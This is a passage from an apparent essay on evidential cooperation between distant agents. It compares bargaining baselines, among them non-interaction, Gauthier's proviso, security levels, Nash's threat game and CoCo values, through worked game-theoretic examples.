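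The last two readings are hard to separate in ECL, where a deal consists only of correlated decisions. An agent that thought a deal was impossible would have to think that its own choice was no evidence about the other's. The readings can differ for agents who trade by simulating each other. For example, two copies of one program might think trade is impossible because they can't run simulations, but still know that they will decide alike. If they follow evidential decision theory, they would still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas they would defect if their decisions were uncorrelated.

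Treutlein's equilibrium corresponds to the reading on which decisions are uncorrelated. For two agents with separable utilities and ordinary self-interested default actions, this reading gives the same answer as the two based on what the agents know or believe. Only the reading on which the other agent doesn't exist can give a different answer, and the forest example is a good reason to reject it.

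### Gauthier's proviso

Philosophers faced a similar choice when they tried to derive morality from a bargain. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) looks for the moral rules that rational people pursuing their own interests would agree on, so he has to say what position they bargain from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him and the economist James Buchanan among the leading Hobbesian contractarians, but they disagree about the baseline. Buchanan starts from what he calls the natural distribution, which is what people end up with when they produce, plunder and defend themselves as suits them, without any agreement. Gauthier thinks this baseline counts what people gain by plunder in their favor when they bargain.

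Gauthier replaces it with a condition he calls the proviso, which he derives from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke. Before they bargain, people may not better their own situation by worsening someone else's, unless they have no other way to avoid becoming worse off themselves. One person worsens another's situation if the other would have been better off in the first person's absence. Pushing a stranger into a pond makes the stranger worse off, since the stranger would have stayed dry if nobody had been there. Walking past a stranger who has already fallen in does not, because the stranger would have been no better off alone.

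For Ana and Ben, the proviso leads to (0, 0). It rules out the harmful action, which would hurt Ben without protecting Ana from anything. It lets Ben keep the forest that Ana hates, because he would lose something by giving it up and would have had it if she did not exist. Buchanan's starting point also leads to (0, 0) here, because Ana can't plunder Ben without contact, even though she can hurt him from another universe.

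Gauthier illustrates the difference between the two baselines with a society of masters and slaves. Coercion burdens the masters and makes the slaves miserable, so both groups would gain if the masters gave it up and the slaves went on serving voluntarily. As an invented example, suppose that slavery is worth 6 to the masters and −2 to the slaves, that free cooperation would produce 10 units to divide, and that each group would have 2 if it lived without the other. Splitting the gains over slavery evenly gives the masters 9 and the slaves 1, whereas splitting the gains over living apart evenly gives each group 5.

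Gauthier argues that the first bargain would not last, because once the masters give up coercion, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving for 1 when they could leave and get 2. More generally, he thinks cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and to depend on ideology, entrenched history or unequal technology. Ben is in a similar position to the former slaves under the security baseline, since he would do better to ignore that deal.

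Gauthier also appeals to fairness, writing that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position" (quoted in Lehning's *Right Constraints?*). Lehning notes that people in Gauthier's theory have rights before they agree on anything, whereas Buchanan derives rights from the agreement.

One difficulty is that the masters already have 6, so they will refuse a deal that gives them 5, and slaves who insist on it will remain slaves. Gauthier accepts that the weaker side may then have to accept less than a fair bargain. He also admits that people with better technology will often be in the masters' position. This objection largely doesn't apply to agents in separate universes, since neither already benefits at the other's expense. When Ana agrees to measure from (0, 0), she gives up only a threat that would leave her worse off if she carried it out.

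She could still refuse those terms, just as Ben could refuse any terms that took her power into account, and it isn't obvious whose refusal should prevail. Gauthier answers that rational people will become disposed to turn down any deal that gives them less than a fair share, measured from a baseline without coercion. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, examines whether a society of such people could last. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman had earlier found a free-rider problem. People who accept unfair deals have more chances to cooperate and still benefit when other people's refusals discourage exploiters.

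Koons models this as a game for three people. If all three turn down unfair deals, each gets 5. A person who starts accepting them loses nothing and might gain if an exploiter turns up, so the arrangement can break down. Koons proposes that people should also refuse to cooperate with anyone who accepts unfair deals. Accepting them then reduces a person's payoff from 5 to 0, so the arrangement is stable. But the revised game has other stable outcomes, including some in which two exploiters get 4 each from a third person who accepts their terms and gets 1.

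The refusing disposition also has infinitely many versions, one for each conception of a fair share. Koons concludes that defining fairness is essentially a coordination problem, and uses this to criticise Gauthier's defence of a baseline without coercion. If he is right, people need to settle on the same baseline, and the argument about refusal doesn't determine which one. This is a smaller problem for distant agents than for Gauthier, who wants to derive morality from rationality alone. Distant agents mostly need a baseline that others will also think of, and "what each would do anyway" is at least easy to think of. Ana can work out her default action without a theory of how Ben would respond to threats.

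Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, argues that Gauthier compares a deal with what would have happened if the negotiators had never met, when he should compare it with what would happen if they failed to agree. Viminitz thinks the difference is often "a matter of life and death". Two armies facing each other across a border would be at peace if they had never met, but might go to war if they failed to agree. If there are more than two agents, the objection applies even when they are in separate universes and never meet, because when a deal among all of them fails, some may still make a smaller one.

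### When two of three can do better by themselves

Treutlein builds his main argument against the non-interaction baseline on this possibility. He constructs a separable game with three players, in which players 1 and 2 each have a goal of their own and also share a goal. What each choice contributes to the players is as follows:

| Choice | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
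| Player 1 pursues its own goal | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Player 2 pursues its own goal | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Player 1 or 2 pursues their shared goal | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Player 1 or 2 pursues a three-way compromise | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Player 3 pursues its own goal | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Player 3 also has two options that do nothing for anyone. If all three pursue their own goals, they get (5, 5, 15), with player 3 doing well because it happens to benefit from what the other two do for themselves. If players 1 and 2 both choose the three-way compromise, all three do better, with payoffs of (6, 6, 17). This is also the Nash solution measured from the non-interaction baseline.

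But players 1 and 2 have no reason to accept 6, because they can get 8 each by both pursuing their shared goal, which leaves player 3 with 5. A better-designed deal can't keep them in either if it still gives player 3 its 15. Player 3 produces 5 for itself, so the other two would have to supply 10. If they share the burden equally, their best plan is to spend five sixths of their effort on the compromise and one sixth on the shared goal, which gives them 6⅓ each. If the deal instead favours player 1 by holding player 2 at 5, player 1 can get at most about 7.1, which is still less than 8.

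A deal is coalitionally stable if no group of agents can make all its members better off by leaving it. In this game, no stable deal gives everyone at least their baseline payoff. Treutlein takes this as a strong sign that the Nash equilibrium may be the wrong disagreement point.

In another of his examples, the problem is the bargaining rule instead. The baseline there is (3, 3, 3), and players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by cooperating with each other. The Nash solution gives them only 4.33 each and gives 5.67 to a third player who can do little for them, so they would leave the deal. A different rule could have picked (5, 5, 3), which is stable and leaves nobody below the baseline. In the game with the baseline of (5, 5, 15), changing the rule can't help as long as the deal has to give every player at least their baseline payoff.

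The trouble comes from the 10 of player 3's 15 units that are by-products of players 1 and 2 pursuing separate goals. Player 3 gets 15 if no decisions are correlated, but only 5 if the other two cooperate without it. It would also get 5 if they did not exist, so by Gauthier's standard their cooperation doesn't make player 3 worse off, even though it loses two thirds of what it would otherwise have had.

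Treutlein suggests an alternative in which each agent expects the best it can do for itself plus the least that others would do for it while behaving sensibly:

$$d_j=\max_{a_j}u_{j,j}(a_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}A_{i,j}$$

$A_{i,j}$ is the least that agent $i$ contributes to agent $j$ under any plan that is Pareto optimal for some group containing $i$, including $i$ alone. A plan is Pareto optimal for a group if no other plan is better for one member without being worse for another. Under this definition, other agents can neglect $j$ or form a group that incidentally harms it, but they can't accept a worse outcome for themselves just to hurt $j$ and improve their bargaining position.

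In the three-player game, player 3 can produce 5 for itself. Players 1 and 2 each contribute 5 to player 3 when they act alone, but 0 when they pursue their shared goal, so player 3 is guaranteed nothing from them. Player 1 also produces 5 for itself. It is guaranteed nothing from player 2, who might act alone, or from player 3, who has nothing to give. The same is true of player 2 with respect to players 1 and 3, so the baseline is (5, 5, 5).

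With two agents and no ties, the formula gives the non-interaction baseline. Among sensible plans, an agent contributes least to its only partner when it pursues its own aims, because a plan that gave the partner less would be worse for the partner and no better for the agent. Ana and Ben therefore still measure from (0, 0). The two baselines differ only when a third party can gain or lose from other agents' cooperation.

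Treutlein's alternative baseline doesn't guarantee stability when combined with the Nash solution, although he presents it as doing so. The Nash solution measured from (5, 5, 5) has players 1 and 2 divide their effort equally between the shared goal and the compromise. The payoffs are (7, 7, 11), and players 1 and 2 can still get 8 each by leaving. Treutlein does prove that every separable game has at least one stable deal if outsiders respond as the formula assumes. One such deal in this game is (8, 8, 5), but it is just the private deal between players 1 and 2. Lowering player 3's baseline makes a stable deal possible, but the agents would need a further condition to make sure they choose one. They could, for instance, treat what each group can get for itself as a constraint, as Ray and Vohra do.

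This problem is more serious for the original baseline if agents can limit their cooperation to a smaller group. Treutlein thinks this seems possible, and in a large world there would be a great many groups to choose from. But evidential reasoning may make leaving less attractive. If players 1 and 2 drop a wider deal whenever a smaller one gives them more, this is evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same, and players 1 and 2 may be the ones left out of some of those other deals. They would then have to weigh the 2 extra units against what they expect to lose in other deals. Treutlein's game contains no such other deals, so we can't use it to tell which consideration is stronger.

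### If agents correlate mainly with those who share their values

All this assumes that an agent's choice is evidence about what agents with different values do. DiGiovanni doubts that this is true to any useful extent, at least for humans and early AI systems, and probably for advanced superintelligences too. DiGiovanni published the essay in December 2025, some time after writing it, and still thinks it "basically holds up". Jim made much the same case in a 2023 draft, *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, but no longer agrees with all of it and considers DiGiovanni's version better.

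If the decisions of agents with different values are uncorrelated, the outcome is the non-interaction baseline. Agents who share values will still decide alike, but with separable utilities they would have pursued the same aims anyway. There are then no gains to divide, so no rule for dividing them is needed.

A weak correlation leaves something to divide, and Treutlein's model gives an idea of how much. He considers two value systems in mirror-image positions, whose holders can spend their resources on either set of goals. Each agent thinks that a share $p$ of the others have its own values. He argues that doubts about whether other agents are similar enough to cooperate can go into the same number, so a high $p$ can also represent DiGiovanni's view. If utility grows with the square root of the resources spent on a goal, the Nash solution improves on the non-interaction baseline by

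$$\frac{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}{p}-1$$

The gain falls quickly as $p$ rises, because an agent expects help from fewer partners and each partner also gives less. Armstrong called this a "double decrease". The gain falls more slowly if utility grows with the logarithm of resources, so that the first few units spent on a goal are worth a lot. The last column assumes a stock of a billion units.

| Share with the same values ($p$) | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
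|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns and $p$ at 90%, agents who disagreed about the baseline would be arguing over how to divide an improvement of less than 1%. With logarithmic returns, the improvement would still be worth dividing, so DiGiovanni's doubt settles the question only if the correlation is extremely weak or returns diminish slowly.

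Correlation may also weaken gradually as values diverge. Players 1 and 2 in Treutlein's game share a goal, so they might correlate strongly with each other and hardly at all with player 3. If the wider deal failed, they would probably still cooperate with each other, and the payoffs would be (8, 8, 5). Player 3 could expect its payoff of 15 only if players 1 and 2 also failed to cooperate with each other.

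## Should the baseline be the worst outcome, or the threats each agent would choose?

The non-interaction baseline leaves out harm that agents could do to each other. The security baseline includes such harm even when nobody has a reason to inflict it, while the threat baseline includes it only when it would improve somebody's share of the deal.

### What an agent can guarantee itself

An agent's maximin payoff is the most it can be sure of if it has to choose first and the other agent then does its worst. Its minimax payoff is the least the other agent can hold it to if the other has to choose first and the agent then makes the best of it:

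$$\text{maximin}=\max_{a_i}\min_{a_j}u_i(a_i,a_j)\qquad\text{minimax}=\min_{a_j}\max_{a_i}u_i(a_i,a_j)$$

An agent's minimax payoff is never lower than her maximin payoff, because it assumes she chooses second, after seeing her opponent's choice. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. Her maximin payoff is −1, because a hostile opponent who sees her coin can make her lose, and her minimax payoff is 1, because she can match the coin she sees. If both players can toss their coins instead of choosing a side, both payoffs become 0. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two payoffs are always equal when two players can randomise, so we can call both the agent's security level.

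With separable utilities the two are equal even without randomising, because the worst thing the other agent can do is the same whatever the first agent does:

$$s_i=\max_{a_i}u_{i,i}(a_i)+\min_{a_j}u_{j,i}(a_j)$$

The first term also appears in the non-interaction baseline. The two baselines differ only in the assumption about the other agent. That difference lowers Ben's payoff from 0 to −10 and leaves Ana's at 0.

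Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, considers the pair of security levels a reasonable disagreement point, since each agent can guarantee itself that much even against an opponent trying to harm it. An agent also needs to know only what the other agent could do, not what it wants, but for distant agents that is hardly easier to work out. The worst that the inhabitants of other universes could do to human values is presumably very bad, and bears little relation to what they are likely to do. An action that nobody would ever take can therefore change the division, a weakness the security baseline shares with the normalising methods that Treutlein rejects.

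### What the folk theorems show

Security levels have a firmer place in what economists call folk theorems, which describe the outcomes players can sustain when each can make its behaviour depend on the other's. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for games in which each player submits a computer program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before acting.

Suppose Ana and Ben want to sustain (2, 2). Ana submits a program that helps Ben if his program is the intended one and harms him otherwise. Ben submits a program that helps Ana if her program is the intended one and does his own work otherwise. If either submitted a different program, Ben would get at most −10 and Ana at most 0, instead of 2. Neither has a reason to switch, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium.

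This argument also works for any other outcome that gives Ana at least 0 and Ben at least −10. It fails below those levels because a player could do better with a program that ignores the other player and secures the guaranteed minimum. On the frontier, Ana and Ben can sustain every outcome from (3, −1) through (2, 2) to (0, 8/3). They can also sustain outcomes that would not normally be called deals, such as (2.5, −6), where Ben helps Ana fully while she spends half her effort harming him. Ben would go along with this because refusing would leave him at −10.

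Conditional commitments can fail by being circular. If Ana's program does whatever Ben's does, and Ben's does the opposite of Ana's, no pair of actions fits both. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this and shows that a single game with simple commitment devices can sustain every feasible outcome that gives both players at least their security levels. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the idea to players with private information. Players who can also make disclosure of that information conditional can sustain even more outcomes.

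A security level is therefore a limit on what an agent can be made to accept, but that doesn't mean the agents should measure gains from it. The folk theorems bear only on the baseline's role as a floor, and the floor they set is very low. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) similarly concludes that these theorems leave so many equilibria that game theorists still have to recommend one.

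One account of bargaining would justify the security baseline, but it requires a last offer that someone can reject, and agents in separate universes have no such offer. In Narahari's account, players commit to two plans before they negotiate, a defensive one to use if they reject the last offer themselves and an offensive one to use if the other side rejects it. If Ana walked out, she would do her own work and get 0. If Ben walked out, she would harm him and he would get −10. Each person's disagreement payoff is what they would get by walking out, which explains how the baseline can combine two different actions by Ana.

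### Nash's threat game

Nash had set aside the case in which each side can hurt the other without its consent. He took it up in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), where he assumed that the two parties can discuss a joint plan and that something will enforce their agreement. Before negotiating, each player names a threat, a default action that it commits itself to carry out if they don't agree. The two threats, played against each other, produce a disagreement point, and the players then receive the Nash solution measured from that point:

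$$w_i(t_1,t_2)=f_i\big(F,\;(u_1(t_1,t_2),\,u_2(t_1,t_2))\big)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the threats, $F$ is the feasible set, $f_i$ is player $i$'s payoff in the Nash solution, and $w_i$ is what player $i$ ends up with. The threat baseline comes from a pair of threats that form a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs $w_i$, which means neither player could raise its own $w_i$ by choosing a different threat. Because each player expects to reach a deal, the harm it would suffer from carrying out its threat matters to it only through the effect on the disagreement point.

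Every deal lies on the frontier, so when there are two players, a change of threat that helps one hurts the other. All equilibria of the threat game therefore lead to the same deal. Treutlein thinks that threat points still exist with more than two players, but that there may be several with different outcomes.

Nash also derived this solution from axioms. He added two conditions to those of 1950, both about the default actions open to the players:

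- Taking away some of a player's default actions never gives that player a better deal.
- For each player, there is some way of restricting both sides to a single default action that doesn't give that player a better deal.

The second condition is less obvious than the first. It effectively assumes that a player with a choice of defaults does at least as well as in the worst case where both defaults are fixed in advance.

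To prove this, suppose player 1 loses every default action except its best threat. By the first condition, its deal doesn't improve. By the second, we can also restrict player 2 to some single default action without improving player 1's deal. Both defaults are then fixed, so the 1950 solution applies. Player 1's best threat guarantees it at least its share in the threat game whatever player 2's default is, so its original deal must have been at least that good. The same holds for player 2. Their shares in the threat game are already on the frontier, so neither player can get more without the other getting less, and these shares are the solution.

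The first condition rules out the non-interaction baseline. A game from Roger Myerson's textbook, which Narahari works through, can show why. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and if they agree, they can divide 10 units however they like.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −5 | 0, 10 |

Right is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does, and player 1's best reply is Bottom. If both pursue their own interests, they therefore get (0, 10), which leaves nothing to divide. If player 1 can't use Bottom as its default action, its default has to be Top. The disagreement point then becomes (−5, 1), and an even split of the gains gives (2, 8). Player 1 is 2 units better off because it lost an option. This can't happen in Nash's threat game, because player 1 could already have chosen Top as its threat.

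| Baseline | Disagreement point | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interaction | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Threat | (−5, 1) | (2, 8) |
| Security | (0, 1) | (4.5, 5.5) |

Player 1, like Ana, does best under the security baseline. That baseline gives player 1 a payoff of 0, calculated as if player 1 plays Bottom, and player 2 a payoff of 1, calculated as if player 1 plays Top.

How much this counts against the non-interaction baseline depends on whether player 1 could have bound itself to Top. If it couldn't, gaining from a lost option isn't paradoxical, since an army that burns its bridges hopes to gain in the same way. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, use a condition much like Nash's first one and concede that ordinary equilibrium play violates it. They argue that an arbitrator should reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them,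 but distant agents have no arbitrator.

### Threats as a zero-sum game

The threat game becomes much simpler when utility is transferable. By the share formula, player 1 gets half of the total $S$ plus half of $u_1-u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the no-deal payoffs. The total doesn't depend on the threats. Player 1 therefore tries to make the difference as large as possible, and player 2 tries to make it as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game, which economists call the difference game. If $\delta$ is its minimax value, the players get

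$$x_1=\frac{S+\delta}{2}\qquad x_2=\frac{S-\delta}{2}$$

Kalai and Kalai call this the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. They get the name from a way of splitting any two-player game in two. If $A$ and $B$ are the tables of the players' payoffs, then

$$(A,B)=\left(\frac{A+B}{2},\frac{A+B}{2}\right)+\left(\frac{A-B}{2},\frac{B-A}{2}\right)$$

In the first game on the right, both players always get the same payoff, so they both want the cell with the highest payoff. The second game is zero-sum. The CoCo value adds the best payoff from the first game to the minimax value of the second.

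Kalai and Kalai illustrate it with two hot-dog vendors, who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without a deal, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most together, $680, if the first had the beach to herself. An equal split would give each $340. The zero-sum part then adds $100 to the first vendor's share and subtracts $100 from the second's, so the value is $440 and $240. To reach it, the first vendor takes the beach, earns $600, and pays the second $160 to stay at the airport. Each vendor's best threat is to go to the beach, which each would do without a deal, so the threat and non-interaction baselines coincide.

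The two baselines differ when an agent has a damaging action that it would use only as a threat. Kalai and Kalai describe a "Sacrifice" game in which one player can leave both at 0 or give up 1 so that the other gains 3. These are also the payoffs from Ana doing her own work and from Ana helping Ben. If money can change hands, the CoCo value is 1 for each, and the player who benefits pays the other 2. Now add Ana's third action, which leaves her at −1 and Ben at −10. The best total is still 2, but the value of the difference game rises from 0 to 9. The CoCo value becomes 5.5 for Ana and −3.5 for Ben, who pays 6.5 for help that is worth 3 to him.

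Unequal power to threaten is not the same as unequal security. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, give an example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Each player has a security level of 0, so the security baseline splits the total of 3 evenly. But if player 1 chooses Top, it ends up 1 ahead of player 2 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 has no comparable move, because neither of its choices affects the difference between their payoffs. The value of the difference game is 1, so the threat baseline gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1.

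For agents whose utilities are both transferable and separable, finding the best threat doesn't even require thinking about the other's threat. Agent $i$ picks the action that maximises

$$u_{i,i}(a_i)-u_{i,j}(a_i)$$

which is its own benefit minus the other's. For Ana this is 0 if she does her own work, −4 if she helps and 9 if she does harm. A harmful action is thus worth threatening if it costs the other more than it costs the agent (and an agent can profit by acquiring one). Distant agents can't send each other money, however, and their utilities have no common unit. They have to replace the plain difference with one weighted by the exchange rate along the frontier. At Ana's exchange rate of one to three, she maximises three times her own no-deal payoff minus Ben's. Because of the corner at (2, 2), a threat that costs her 1 gains her nothing unless it takes more than 7 units from him.

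Kohlberg and Neyman extend the value to any number of players with transferable utility. They divide the players into a group and everyone else, let the two sides play a zero-sum game over the difference in their total payoffs, and repeat this for every possible group. A player's value is

$$\gamma_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\delta_{i,k}$$

where $\delta_{i,k}$ is the average result for groups of size $k$ that include player $i$. In one of their examples, each of four players gets 1 if the first approves and 0 if not. The first player's value is 1.5 and the others get 5/6 each. If refusing would cost the first player $c$, its value drops to $1.5-c/4$, until at $c=2$ the advantage disappears and everyone gets 1. With a very large number of players and a small fixed cost, the player with the veto gets about a quarter of everything.

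Using threats as the baseline doesn't remove the instability that arises with the non-interaction baseline in larger groups. In the game where Treutlein finds a non-interaction baseline of (3, 3, 3), each player's best threat is to pursue its own goal, so the threat baseline is also (3, 3, 3) and the Nash solution is just as unstable.

### A threat that leaves its target worse off than no deal

With the threat baseline, a player can end up with less than if nobody had ever thought of a deal. Treutlein shows this with a two-player game. Call the players Row and Column, with Row's payoff first:

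| | Column plays $a_1$ | Column plays $a_2$ | Column plays $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays $b_1$** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Row plays $b_2$** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without $a_3$ this is a prisoner's dilemma, with (4, 4) if both cooperate and (3, 3) if both defect. The third column adds a way for Column to hurt Row badly at a small cost to itself. (The utilities aren't separable, because Row's choice matters to Column only if Column doesn't play $a_3$.)

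The frontier runs in straight lines from (2, 5) to (4, 4) to (5, 2). If the baseline is the ordinary equilibrium, (3, 3), the product of the players' gains is largest at (4, 4), so each player gets 4.

To find the threat baseline, look at the part of the frontier between (2, 5) and (4, 4), where Column's payoff is $6-x$/2 if Row's is $x$. Measured from a disagreement point $(d_R, d_C)$, the Nash solution on that stretch gives Row

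$$x=6+\frac{d_R}{2}-d_C$$

Column wants this number to be low. If Row's default is $b_2$, Column can change its default from $a_2$ to $a_3$, which lowers Column's no-deal payoff from 3 to 2 but Row's from 3 to −3. Row then can't do better than $b_2$, since $b_1$ would lower Row's no-deal payoff to −4 without lowering Column's. The threat baseline is therefore (−3, 2), and the formula gives Row 2.5 and Column 4.75.

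The security baseline is (−3, 3). Column can hold Row to −3 by playing $a_3$, and Row can hold Column to 3 by playing $b_2$. The formula would give Row 1.5, which is beyond the end of the frontier, so the solution is the endpoint (2, 5).

| Baseline | Disagreement point | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interaction | (3, 3) | 4 | 4 |
| Threat | (−3, 2) | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Security | (−3, 3) | 2 | 5 |

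Treutlein gives the threat-based result as (5.5, 2.75), but these are gains over the threat point of (−3, 2), so the actual payoffs are (2.5, 4.75). His conclusion still holds, because Row's 2.5 is less than the 3 it would have had if both players had pursued their own interests. His text also assigns the $a$ actions to player 1, although the first payoff in each cell belongs to the player who chooses between $b_1$ and $b_2$.

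Row could refuse anything below 3 and still let Column measure gains from the threat point. The result would be (3, 4.5), so Column would keep most of what it had gained by threatening, and Row would gain nothing from the deal.

### Equilibrium reasoning doesn't choose between them

Such a lopsided outcome still passes the test of rational belief that Treutlein applies. He proves that the Nash solution measured from the threat point is always a dependency equilibrium, even if it leaves an agent worse off than the ordinary equilibrium would.

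His proof uses a more general result about a proposed outcome and a set of fallback actions, one for each agent. The outcome is a dependency equilibrium if no agent could do better than the proposed outcome by any response to the others' fallbacks. This is because, if each agent believes that the others will do their part if it does its own, and will otherwise turn to their fallbacks, doing its part is the best it can do.

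Equilibrium threats can serve as the fallbacks because no agent can get more than its payoff from the deal by responding differently to the others' threats. Suppose an agent could. If it named that response as its own threat, its disagreement payoff would be higher than its payoff from the original deal. The Nash solution never gives anyone less than their disagreement payoff, so the agent would gain by changing its threat, which is impossible in equilibrium.

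In a two-player game, each agent's fallback can be the action that harms the other most. Every outcome in which both get at least their security levels then passes the test, as in the folk theorems. All three outcomes in the Row and Column game are dependency equilibria.

Beliefs that fit together can still be unjustified, and the beliefs behind (4, 4) are easier to justify than those behind (2.5, 4.75). For (4, 4), Row can believe that Column will compromise if Row does and will otherwise pursue its own interests, which is what would happen if both agents reasoned similarly. For (2.5, 4.75), Row has to believe that if it pursues its own interests, Column will probably do something that hurts them both. Similarity doesn't suggest this, since two agents who reason alike would more naturally both lose interest in a deal than have one defect and the other punish it. Row needs some other reason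 to expect punishment, such as a belief that agents like Column commit to it.

### Can an agent commit itself if nobody is watching?

If there is no deal, Column would rather play $a_2$ and get 3 than carry out its threat and get 2. The threat baseline therefore assumes that Column can commit in advance to an action it would later prefer not to take. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, whom Kalai and Kalai quote, distinguish bargaining with variable threats, where each side can choose among several ways to retaliate and commit to one, from bargaining with fixed threats, where the situation alone determines what happens without an agreement. Narahari likewise recommends the equilibrium baseline for players who can't commit until a disagreement occurs, and the threat baseline for players who can commit to a single plan and would carry it out no matter who caused the breakdown.

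Treutlein doubts that the threat point suits bargaining between humans, insofar as they can't credibly commit to carrying out their threats. He adds that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. He finds it plausible that threats matter even less in ECL, but leaves the question open.

The commitment doesn't have to be very reliable to influence Row. If Row refuses the deal and plays $b_2$, it gets 3 if Column was bluffing and −3 if not. The deal gives it 2.5. Row should therefore accept if it thinks the chance that Column would carry out the threat is more than 1 in 12.

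Making the threat is a bigger gamble for Column. It gets 4.75 if Row gives in and 2 if Row refuses, compared with 4 from a friendly deal. If the friendly deal is certain, the threat is worth making only if Row gives in at least 73% of the time. Ana gets 2.5 if Ben gives in and −1 if he does his own work instead, compared with 2 from the friendly deal, so he would have to give in at least 86% of the time. The threat game leaves out this risk because, as Narahari notes, it assumes that disagreement is extremely unlikely.

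If they were bargaining face to face, Column could try to convince Row by signing a contract with a penalty clause or by first carrying out threats against other people. Both methods work only if Row can observe them. Even the tacit bargaining that Schelling (1956) describes in *An Essay on Bargaining* takes place between adversaries who "watch and interpret each other's behavior". If Column were in a separate universe, no commitment it made would change what Row expected, but Column would still lose 1 unit by keeping the commitment if there was no deal.

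But this is a causal argument, and an equally good causal argument shows that distant agents shouldn't cooperate at all. Someone who accepts evidential reasoning about cooperation must also apply it to threats. Column has a reason to bind itself if its decision to do so is evidence that agents like Row expect to encounter such commitments and give in to them. Whether it is evidence of that depends on how Row forms its expectations.

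Agents who simulate each other or read each other's programs are in the best position to make threats. Row can't see what Column does, but it can work out what Column's program would do. If that program plays $a_3$ whenever there is no deal, it won't back down, so Column can commit to the threat without Row seeing it carried out. But Column can also examine Row's program, and may find that it never accepts less than 3. The folk theorems allow for a pair of programs that settles on (2.5, 4.75) and a pair that settles on (4, 4), so the ability to commit doesn't determine who gives way.

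A threat also needs a trigger. Column never learns whether Row kept its side of the deal, so it can only punish a predicted refusal. An agent that simulates others has predictions to act on, but in ECL an agent's main evidence about the others is its own choice. If it concludes that there is no deal, carrying out the threat would hurt both itself and someone else, and could no longer change anyone's mind. It would do this only if it had adopted the policy earlier and stuck to it.

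If an agent in ECL is inclined to adopt the policy and threaten others, similar agents probably are too, and some of them may be able to hurt it. Suppose Ben had a harmful action just like Ana's. Each would threaten the other, making the threat baseline (−11, −11). The Nash solution would still be (2, 2), the same as from (0, 0), but a failed deal would now leave each of them 11 units worse off than if both had done their own work. In the original example, threats benefit Ana only because Ben can't make any. To count on that advantage in a large world, she would have to believe that her choice is evidence mainly about agents who can harm others without being harmed themselves.

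## Can a shared prior supply the default?

Agents who never meet don't know whom they are dealing with. Ben hopes to cooperate with Ana but can't find out whether, without a deal, she would do her own work or harm him. At best, he can estimate how common each type of agent is. The prior-based baseline uses such estimates to give each possible type a probability. It also gives each type one or more default actions, and takes the expected payoffs as the disagreement point.

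Treutlein's formula for a large world needs only a small extension to do this. If $s(a\mid t)$ is the probability that an agent of type $t$ would take action $a$ by default, the disagreement payoff of type $t$ is

$$d_t=\sum_a s(a\mid t)\,u_{t,t}(a)+(n-1)\sum_{t'}p(t'\mid t)\sum_a s(a\mid t')\,u_{t',t}(a)$$

As before, the first term is what the agent does for itself and the second is what it expects from others, but each is now an average over possible defaults. Treutlein gives each type a single default action, though he suggests that later models could let disagreement points differ between subtypes. The formula does not specify the defaults. It gives the non-interaction baseline if everyone is sure to pursue their own aims, and the threat baseline if everyone is sure to carry out their best threat.

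The probabilities matter even when the defaults are certain. In one of Treutlein's examples, each agent holds one of two sets of values and can contribute either 1 unit to one goal or about 0.71 to each of the two goals. If the two types of agent are equally common, each goal gets 0.5 per agent without a deal and 0.71 with one. If three quarters of agents have the first set of values, the baseline moves to (0.75, 0.25), and Treutlein's version of the Nash solution gives (0.92, 0.39).

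That version raises each type's gain to the power of its prior probability before multiplying, so common types count for more. With equal powers, the result would be about (0.88, 0.48). The weights come from Harsanyi and Selten's *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972), which extends Nash's theory to bargainers who are unsure of each other's types. One of their conditions explains the weights. Splitting a type into two that differ only in name should not change the deal, and it doesn't if the new types share the old one's weight.

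### When harm is only a possibility

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that, without a deal, an agent in Ana's position would harm Ben with probability $q$ and would otherwise do her own work. The baseline is then $(-q,-10q)$. Like the threat baseline, it includes Ana's loss from doing the harm, so no value of $q$ gives the security baseline of (0, −10).

At (2, 2), Ana's gain over the baseline is $2+q$ and Ben's is $2+10q$. If Ana cuts back her help, Ben loses 3 units for each unit she gains. That raises the product of their gains only if his gain is more than three times hers, so the solution stays at (2, 2) as long as

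$$2+10q\le 3(2+q)$$

or $q\le 4/7$, about 57%. Beyond that, Ana's payoff is $(8+7q)/6$.

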